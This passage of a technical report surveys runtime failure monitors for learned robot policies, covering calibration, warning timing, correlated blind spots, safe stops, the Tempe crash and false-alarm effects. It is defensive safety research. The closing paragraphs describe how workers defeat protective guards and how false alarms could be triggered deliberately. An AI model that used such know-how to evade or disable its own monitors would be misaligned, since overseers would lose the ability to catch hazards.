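Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of the two signs is reliable across tasks. The accuracy results in the table hardly support that. The combination beat plan disagreement on three tasks and lost on three, badly in the kitchen, where the other sign was unreliable. It did better on timing, beating plan disagreement on four of the six tasks. The researchers devised the timing measure, which takes how much of a failed run has passed at the first alarm, counting a miss as the whole run, and weighs it against the share of warnings that are right.

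With the other policy, X-VLA, the combination scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on every task. The gap between the policies may have little to do with the detector, because a monitor's warnings are more often right when more runs fail.

### Why a threshold set in testing can fail in use

Conformal calibration assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which can stop being true when the owner gives the robot a new job. *SAFE* tested several detectors, and one of the simpler ones measures how close a policy's internal activity is to that of past successes and failures. In one simulated test, it rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 88% of the time on familiar tasks and 53% of the time on an unfamiliar one. In RESCUE, the false alarm rate on new runs was 26.5%, against a target of 5%.

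Policies fail more often on unfamiliar tasks, which can make a monitor's warnings more likely to be right. According to *SAFE*, success rates drop from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones. If a monitor catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes, about 41% of its warnings are right when 15% of runs fail, and 83% are right when 55% fail. A larger share of a monitor's warnings can therefore be right on new tasks even if it is worse at telling failures from successes.

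Even when nothing changes, a threshold's true false-alarm rate depends partly on which past runs engineers happened to collect for calibration. The promised 5% is an average over all the sets of runs they might have collected. With 99 calibration runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. With 400, the range narrows to roughly 3–7%.

Repeated checking is a separate problem because small error rates add up over a run. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step has about a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 independent steps. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per step. In practice, neighbouring steps look alike, so errors cluster and the chance is lower, but the per-step rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

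Engineers can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes 400 successful runs and records the highest risk score in each, after adjusting for how scores normally vary over a run. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it sets the threshold at the 381st smallest of these peaks. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing it. In simulations, 4.8% of successful runs triggered false alarms, compared with 7.1% for a single fixed threshold tuned by hand.

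This guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention in a run. Once the robot has responded to a warning, it is on a path that none of the calibration runs took, so the guarantee does not apply to a second warning.

### Gathering evidence in a running score

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, avoid calibration runs altogether. They start from a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the robot a danger score. Unlike the margin in a barrier filter, B is higher when the robot is in more danger. It must meet three conditions:

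- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
- From any state in the safe region, the average value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

If all three hold, a robot that starts where B is 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region. A computer can learn B from data, but the third condition may then fail in states that the data did not cover, or after something about the robot changes. The monitor tests that condition while the robot runs:

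1. A running score M starts at 1.
2. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/B, based on how B has changed recently. If B has been falling, the stake is zero.
3. After the step, it multiplies M by 1 + λ × (change in B).
4. It gives a warning when M reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. For 5%, that is 20.

M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that B will rise. If B does not rise on average, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's average holding can never exceed £1. If many such gamblers play and each stops on reaching £20, at most 5% can get there, however long they play, because if more did, their money alone would push the average above £1.

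Suppose B rises by 20% at every step and the stake is always the maximum. M then also grows by 20% per step and passes 20 at the 17th. If B instead alternates between rising by 20% and falling back, the same stakes return M to its starting value, so ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel out.

The 5% limit applies to each run, no matter how often the monitor checks or when the run ends. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 runs at 5%, an engineer could raise the threshold to 2,000, which would make the monitor slower to react.

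The guarantee assumes that the certificate is valid on the robot in use, so a warning counts as a false alarm only if the certificate still holds. If the certificate is invalid, a warning is correct even in a run that would have gone well. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor gave warnings in 47% of a million runs, but every run stayed in the safe region. Those warnings were correct about the certificate, but a warehouse manager would call them false alarms if they stopped a robot in nearly half its runs without preventing a failure.

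Nor does the guarantee promise that the monitor will catch anything. It limits false alarms and leaves misses to experiment.

Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change during a run. At step t of a run with at most K steps, it is

a^(K − t) / α

where the engineer chooses a. If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls, so an early warning needs stronger evidence. If a is below 1, it starts low and rises, which brings earlier warnings but weakens the guarantee. The table shows three settings for runs of 400 steps with α at 5%. The last column gives results for a system with a valid certificate, from the starting state with the most false alarms.

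| Setting | Threshold at start → end | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Highest observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1,092 → 20 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Constant | 20 → 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Impatient | 7.4 → 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |

The observed rates are well within the limits. With two invalid certificates, about 80% of the starting states led to more warnings from the constant threshold than a valid certificate would allow.

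The researchers then tried the monitor on a robot arm controlled by π0.5. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force, and defined the safe region as a box around the workspace. Without a monitor, the arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When a warning triggered a protective stop, the number fell to 65 with the patient setting, 40 with the constant setting and 19 with the impatient setting. The monitor gave no warnings in runs without faults.

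The best result therefore came from the setting with the weakest guarantee. Cao and colleagues set α to 10% for this test, but the impatient threshold raises the limit on false alarms to about 27%. They accepted the higher limit because missing an exit can have serious consequences on a robot.

Gathering evidence also takes time. In one run with reversed commands, the warning came at step 154, and the arm would have left the box at step 206. But under some faults, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the score had grown enough to trigger a warning.

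### The last useful moment

A warning can come before a failure and still be too late to prevent it. Most tests of detectors don't show how often this happens, partly because it is hard to say when a failure begins. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* marks the start as whichever comes first, the moment the hand loses its grip on the object for the last time or the step by which nine in ten successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reaches. *FailureSpot* (2026) trains a detector to find when a failure begins, but leaves using its warnings to intervene for future work. Neither paper's estimate of when a failure begins shows how much time the robot has left.

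CheckVLA measured directly whether warnings are accurate and early enough, using a simulated kitchen robot. The robot's policy plans 50 actions at a time, about five seconds of movement, and does not use new camera images until the robot has finished them. If a cup slips from the gripper at step 15, the arm keeps moving as if it still held the cup until step 50. CheckVLA adds a world model, which predicts what the camera should show if the planned actions are working. When the images differ from the predictions for long enough, the monitor gives a warning and the policy rewrites the rest of its plan. Rewriting takes about 0.3 seconds, during which the robot carries out three more of the old actions.

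Liu and colleagues disturbed the robot by pushing it, shifting its joints or moving objects, and then tried several ways of rewriting the plan. They defined the deadline as the point after which none of these rewrites could rescue the task. A warning counted as timely only if it came after the disturbance took effect and early enough for the new actions to start before the deadline.

With false alarms limited to about 5% of successful runs, the monitor gave a timely warning for 77.9% of failures. A version that predicted the next images without knowing the planned actions did so for 48.6%. Judging risk from a single moment instead of a short stretch of the run reduced the figure from 77.9% to 66.1%. Single moments are noisy, so a monitor that relies on them needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and it then reacts later or not at all.

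A timely warning often gives the robot only a chance to avoid failure. The best rewriting method rescued 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), which is about software agents, gives a break-even failure rate of d/(r + d) for an intervention that rescues a share r of failing runs and spoils a share d of successful ones. By that formula, a rewrite is worthwhile if more than about 14% of the flagged runs would otherwise have failed. Most of the monitors in RESCUE had to meet a much stricter standard because their warnings triggered a full restart. In runs without added disturbances, CheckVLA raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%.

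As in RESCUE, the deadline depends on the response. For an emergency stop, physics sets the limit. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at its maximum speed, with only friction to hold the object in place. After a run in which the object fell, they searched for the last moment at which a stop would have saved it:

1. They repeated the run and stopped the arm halfway to the fall.
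2. If the object stayed on the tray, they tried a later stop. If it fell, they tried an earlier one.
3. They kept halving the interval until a stop at one step worked and a stop at the next did not.

They did this for failures in 5,775 simulated runs and repeated the search physically for 254 runs on a UR5 arm. Their detector, which mainly tracks how the object moves relative to the tray, learned to warn before that moment. Late warnings counted as errors. On the physical arm, 94.4% of its warnings were right and in time, and its recall was 98.5%. An existing detector that looks for unfamiliar situations flagged every run as a failure, so it had perfect recall but was useless for telling failures from successful runs.

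PREFAIL's success rate depends on its test conditions, in which roughly half of the physical runs ended in a fall. Its figures imply that it wrongly flagged up to about 6% of the harmless runs. At that 6% rate, if only one run in 100 ended in a fall, about one warning in seven would be correct.

The warnings also came very close to the deadline, on average after 93% of the available time had passed. Shangguan and colleagues regard that as a strength because an early stop wastes time. But if the deadline is 0.7 seconds into a run, such a warning leaves only about 0.05 seconds, less than two camera frames. A slow computer or a dropped frame could use that up.

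The researchers also had the arm slow down as the risk rose, rather than wait for a final warning. In one example, the object would have fallen after 0.86 seconds of a 1.2-second movement. The arm slowed partway and finished safely in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

### When the monitor and the planner make the same mistake

A monitor matters most when the planner has missed a hazard, so its miss rate in those cases is more important than its average miss rate. Suppose the planner and the monitor each miss one hazard in 20. If their errors are independent, one hazard in 400 gets past both. If the monitor misses half of the hazards that the planner misses, one in 40 gets past both, even if the monitor still misses one in 20 overall.

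Li and colleagues note that most learned policies inherit vision networks trained on large collections of images and text, which developers then usually freeze or adjust only lightly. A monitor that uses the same kind of network may therefore have the same blind spots as the policy. SAFE and VLA-FAIL read the policy's own internal activity, and FIPER's novelty check reuses the policy's image encoder. If that encoder represents a glass door as open space, all three checks may miss the door.

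Detectors that look for hesitation have a related weakness, because a policy can be wrong without hesitating. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

CheckVLA's monitor uses a separately trained vision network. Liu and colleagues compared its warnings with the policy's own uncertainty when it made each plan, using simulated runs without added disturbances.

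| Policy's uncertainty | Monitor's risk score | Share of runs | Share that failed | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 12% | 25.2% |
| High | Low | 14% | 18% | 10.2% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48% | 48.4% |
| High | High | 9% | 45% | 16.2% |

In nearly half of all failures, the policy was confident and the monitor was not. The policy's uncertainty missed 73.6% of failures and the monitor missed 35.4%. Both missed 25.2%, close to the 26.1% expected if their misses were independent, so these two signals show no sign of shared errors. This is encouraging for monitors trained separately from the planner, but it is not evidence about a monitor built on the planner's own model.

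For such monitors, the evidence is indirect and mixed. Grover's test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that a model won't necessarily repeat its mistake when asked a different question. But when GPT-6 Sol mistook a doll for a bag, a second copy given the same image might well have made the same error, and a better question would not have helped.

The direct test would collect the hazards that a planner missed and compare two monitors on them, one built on the planner's model and one on an unrelated model. None of these studies did that. CheckVLA came closest by training a detector on the policy's internal activity. The detector gave timely warnings of 68.6% of failures, against 77.9% for the separate monitor. However, the detector checked only when the policy made a new plan, while the separate monitor checked every new image, so the difference may come from how often each one checked rather than from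 blind spots the detector shared with the policy.

Developers could use data they already have to test whether the monitor misses the same hazards as the planner, since any log of the planner's unsafe proposals lists hazards it overlooked. Without this test, multiplying the planner's error rate by the monitor's could greatly overstate how safe the robot is.

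## Whether stopping is safe and what false stops lead to

Giving a monitor a veto makes sense if a needless stop does little harm. The monitor in the first worked example raised about 200 false alarms in 10,000 actions. If each one makes a wheeled robot pause for three seconds, the robot loses 10 minutes. If someone has to walk over and restart it, which takes five minutes each time, it loses nearly 17 hours. A two-legged robot that falls in 5% of its sudden stops would fall about 10 times, slightly more often than the monitor catches a hazard.

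A sensitive veto suits the first robot but is hard to defend for the third. Rules that make the robot wait for its planner to try again, or for a person to answer, have the same problem, because the robot still needs somewhere safe to wait, as the stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco showed.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power, the traditional response to danger, makes a two-legged robot fall, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. A wheeled robot usually stays upright without power. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you." Manufacturers told the newspaper they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but few people work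 beside one yet. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage.

When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its tip hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid of that height bends as it falls, so this is only a rough guide, but it could hit anyone within 1.7 metres of its feet. The wheeled robot in the Simplex example had to start braking 0.86 metres from an obstacle. A walking robot with the same speed and brakes would have to start about 2.6 metres from a person to ensure that it could stop, lose power and fall without reaching them.

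Manufacturers have responded in different ways. Neura Robotics makes a 176-pound two-legged robot. The company's founder says that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That should shrink the area where it could hit someone, but it would not protect a person already holding on to it. Dexmate uses a heavy wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it. Nvidia is trying to prevent unnecessary stops with a safety system that interprets sensor data and lets the robot keep working when conditions are safe.

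Most safety standards still assume that a robot is bolted down or stable when it stands still, as IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, points out in a report on humanoids. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

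The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. By June 2026, a committee was reviewing a draft, and ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. ISO says it will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Humanoids working in hospital corridors or home kitchens will need other rules.

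### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The choice between them matters far more for a robot with legs than for one without.

| Stop category | What the machine does | On wheels | On two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Coasts or brakes to a halt | Falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts the power | Slows smoothly, then switches off | Can kneel or sit down first |
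| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | Stands still, ready to resume | Stands still and keeps balancing |

A Category 0 stop works even when the software has failed. A Category 2 stop is the gentlest, but it relies on the same motors, sensors and controller that may have caused the alarm. A robot that stops because somebody is standing in a doorway can reasonably stay powered, but one with an overheating knee motor should probably lower itself to the ground while it still can.

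The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, and both end with the power off. A humanoid therefore needs a way to reach the floor safely before it loses power. If kneeling takes two seconds, the robot keeps moving for two seconds after somebody presses the button, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. An engineer has to allow for that extra movement when choosing a controlled stop for a humanoid, or for the fall when choosing an immediate power cut.

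Cutting power to a wheeled robot can still cause problems. Its arm may have brakes that lock the joints, but a gripper that holds objects by suction or with an electromagnet can drop its load.

### A safe exit for each stage of a task

Even a controlled stop can leave a robot in a dangerous position, because it may interrupt an action that is safe only when complete. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that automation teams define approved exits in advance, so that a robot knows how to leave whatever it is doing when it loses permission to continue. For a robot that makes tea, the exits might look like this:

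| Stage | Result of freezing | Better exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the kettle | Usually harmless | Stop where it is |
| Carrying the kettle | Boiling water stays at arm's length above the floor | Put it down on the nearest clear surface |
| Pouring | Water keeps running and the cup overflows | Tilt the kettle upright, then put it down |
| Letting go of the handle | The kettle may be only half supported | Close the grip again, or finish the release if the kettle is stable |

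Factories may already have some safe ways to stop a process. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, describe orderly ways to interrupt one. Many valves return to a fixed position when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check how much of the robot's work these provisions cover.

The right exit also depends on the reason for stopping. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a withdrawal of permission from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe but unauthorised. If a supervisor reassigns the tea robot, it has time to put the kettle down, but if a child reaches for the kettle, the robot may have to move away from the nearest surface because the child is standing there. A list of exits by stage is therefore a good start, but the monitor has to keep checking the exit itself.

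One proposed test is to withdraw permission at random points in a task and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. This is sensible, but it takes many trials to find a short dangerous moment. If a task lasts 20 seconds and freezing is dangerous for half a second of it, a random withdrawal has a 2.5% chance of falling in that half-second. An engineer would need about 120 trials for a 95% chance of testing it at least once. Deliberately testing the moments likely to be dangerous, such as the start of a pour, would be quicker, with random trials used to look for the ones nobody thought of.

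The case for task-specific exits weakens the argument for a monitor that can only brake. Engineers can verify a short list of exits as they would any other fallback, so the planner does not need to regain authority. But a general-purpose robot may do thousands of tasks, and nobody will write a table of exits for each. The planner might instead propose exits before it starts a task and have a separate component check them, much as Black-Box Simplex stores an escape plan before each move.

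### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Fear of needless stops can also lead engineers to weaken a monitor. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the crash from the car's data.

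| Time before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary |
| 4.2–2.7 s | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
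| 1.5 s | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |
| Impact | The car was travelling at 39 mph |

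The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop before reaching her. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Braking at a gentle 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 98 metres.

Uber's system failed to brake because it kept losing track of where the pedestrian was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she had been crossing the road for several seconds. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

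### One second without braking

When the system finally recognised the danger, a rule meant to guard against false alarms took effect. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The system then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

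If the hazard was still there after that second, the system braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within those two limits. Otherwise, it alerted the operator and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. A rough calculation shows how much each part of the rule mattered, assuming that the car stayed at 43 mph until the new braking began and that Herzberg did not get out of the way.

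| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| The actual response | 39 mph |
| No suppression, but both braking limits kept | 35 mph |
| No suppression, with braking allowed to increase four times as fast | 23 mph |
| Full braking after 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond | 20 mph |

Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have made only a modest difference. The car had 1.2 seconds, but at the rate its braking was allowed to increase, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. The delay did most harm in combination with the other limits. It left the system with 0.2 seconds, in which even instant full braking would have slowed the car by only about 4 mph.

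Such a delay works like a threshold, because a warning takes effect only if it lasts long enough. Winder and Kuchar would delay an alert only if that left time to act, but Uber's rule imposed the delay only in emergencies, when there was least time. The system could have braked moderately while checking the hazard, which would have made a false alarm less violent and a true one more useful.

After the crash, Uber phased out the suppression, let braking increase four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show how the changes would have performed at 45 mph, the limit before the crash.

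Improving the system's predictions would have helped more. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her, so the suppression rule would not have mattered.

### Disabled brakes and a distracted operator

The Volvo had its own automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no arbitration rule for which system took priority if both ordered it to brake.

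Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the successful runs, the slower car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but the results are still good evidence that disabling it removed useful protection. After the crash, Uber resolved the radar interference by moving its radars to another frequency, and resolved the conflict between the two systems by working with Volvo to set priorities.

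That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. The last such glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The system gave no alert when the braking suppression began.

Uber had reason to doubt that the operator was a reliable fallback. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy. In autumn 2017, it also cut the crew from two people to one, although the second person's job was mainly to record events. One person watching a machine that nearly always drives correctly can easily become inattentive, so a threshold that depends on that person's attention is less safe than it looks.

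The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. It also found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. The crash therefore shows that suppressing false alarms can lead to harm, but it is weak evidence that a lower threshold alone would have saved Herzberg.

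Early accounts of the crash differ from the final report. According to the Los Angeles Times in May 2018, the preliminary report said that the system determined braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact and that emergency braking was disabled under computer control. According to the final report, the system recognized an emergency at 1.2 seconds. Uber had entirely disabled Volvo's system, but its own could brake hard in some emergencies, after the one-second delay and within its limits. The newspaper also reported that the road was unlit and that the operator denied using a phone, while the final report described working streetlights and records of the streaming. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that the system alerted the operator as the suppression began, but according to the final report, the alert came only when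 the suppression ended.

### Testing cars for false braking

Uber was right that needless braking can be dangerous. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, into 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with nothing in the way. Some stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also reported that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends caused false braking. A truck's load matters too, since the liquid in a tanker moves when the truck brakes.

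For cars and light trucks, NHTSA has written a rule that requires automatic emergency braking and also tests for false activation. The current text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. The car drives in daylight at 80 kilometres per hour towards two things that should not make it brake:

- a steel plate lying flat on the road, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers roadworks;
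- a gap between two parked vehicles, 4.5 metres wide between their nearest front wheels.

In each test, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to whatever the driver applies. Testers run it with and without the driver braking. The same car must also stop for a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 80 kilometres per hour without the driver's help, so a manufacturer can't pass by making the system either very sensitive or very insensitive.

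The tests are still narrow. They cover only two scenes, neither of which includes the shadows or curved guardrails that truckers complain about, and they don't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in a year of ordinary driving. A car that failed either test would almost certainly be a nuisance, but a car that passed both could still be one.

The automatic emergency braking rule takes effect for most manufacturers on 1 September 2029. NHTSA proposed postponing that date to 1 September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026. Despite the title, the extension is not final, and NHTSA is asking for public comments and for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. It says current systems still have trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in poor light.

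Car manufacturers want larger changes. Their trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court had put the case on hold at the government's request. The association's head argues that without substantial changes, the rule would make cars drive unpredictably and frustrate their drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Neither side's argument settles how many false stops the rule would cause, which is presumably why the agency is asking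 for data.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

False stops may also lead the people around a robot to ignore the monitor's warnings. Alarm designers usually set thresholds low to miss as few dangers as possible. The usual result, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, is that most alarms are false, and people trust them less and respond more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

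Psychologists distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested that expectation in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (published in Human Factors in 2007). In their study, 32 students did a manual tracking task while monitoring a system for faults, helped by an automated aid prone to either false alarms or misses. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The aid prone to false alarms also harmed overall performance more. The sample was small, and students at a simulator have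 less at stake than workers beside a robot.

Other results are mixed. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared pilots flying simulated drones with no aid, a perfect aid, or one of two aids that were each 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the simpler model, in which false alerts mainly affect pilots' trust in the aid when it gives an alert, and misses mainly affect their trust in it when it doesn't.

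It is also unclear why false alarms would do more damage. They might be easier to notice than misses, but Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, note that the effect has appeared even when the two kinds of error looked alike. They used simulated baggage screening to test another explanation, that people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own, and found no such tendency.

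Evidence from driving is even less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both fairly reliable and unreliable warnings. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. One earlier study even found that unreliability had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real danger.

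Most laboratory alarms are also far more likely to be correct than a robot's would be. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection task in which half the trials contained a mine. The detection aid was right in 83% of trials at both of its settings. One setting gave false alarms in 12% of the trials without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, while the other gave false alarms in 24% and missed 10%. Because mines were so common, 79% of the warnings were correct even at the second setting.

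These experiments probably understate the problem for a person who has to approve a robot's restarts. If only one warning in 22 is right, pressing "continue" is the correct response to the other 21, and the person may stop looking closely. The danger is greatest for escalation, which depends on a person's judgement of each case. An automatic stop works even when nobody believes the alarm, unless someone has switched it off.

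### Defeated guards

Factory workers often switch protective devices off. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a 2006 survey by the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The figure relies partly on the judgement of safety specialists, but it is far too high to blame on a few reckless people.

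The reasons were mostly practical. Guards slowed the work down, made it awkward, or got in the way when somebody had to set up a machine or find a fault. A worker who needs to watch a tool while adjusting it may see no way to do the job without bypassing the guard if the machine stops whenever the door opens. The survey covers guards on conventional machines, and false alarms are only one part of the problem. But a robot that stops every few minutes for a coat on a hook gives people the same kind of reason to tape over its sensor, which leaves the monitor unable to detect hazards even if it used to catch 95% of them.

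One way to stop people from disabling a safety device is to make it harder to defeat. The US braking rule largely prohibits manufacturers from giving drivers an off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles and for situations such as towing. This may work in cars, because few owners can rewire the brakes, but factory maintenance staff have the tools and often the keys. ISO 14119, the standard for the interlocks that stop a machine when a guard opens, therefore also calls for designers to reduce the incentive to defeat them, for instance by providing a slow, safe mode for setting up.

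Workers are less likely to disable a monitor that slows the robot for two seconds than one that halts the whole line, which favours mild responses where they are adequate. Checking the robot's logs for how often and how quickly people restart it can also give early warning of trouble. Frequent stops also create a security risk, because anyone who can trigger false alarms, perhaps with just a cardboard cut-out of a person, can halt the robot at will.
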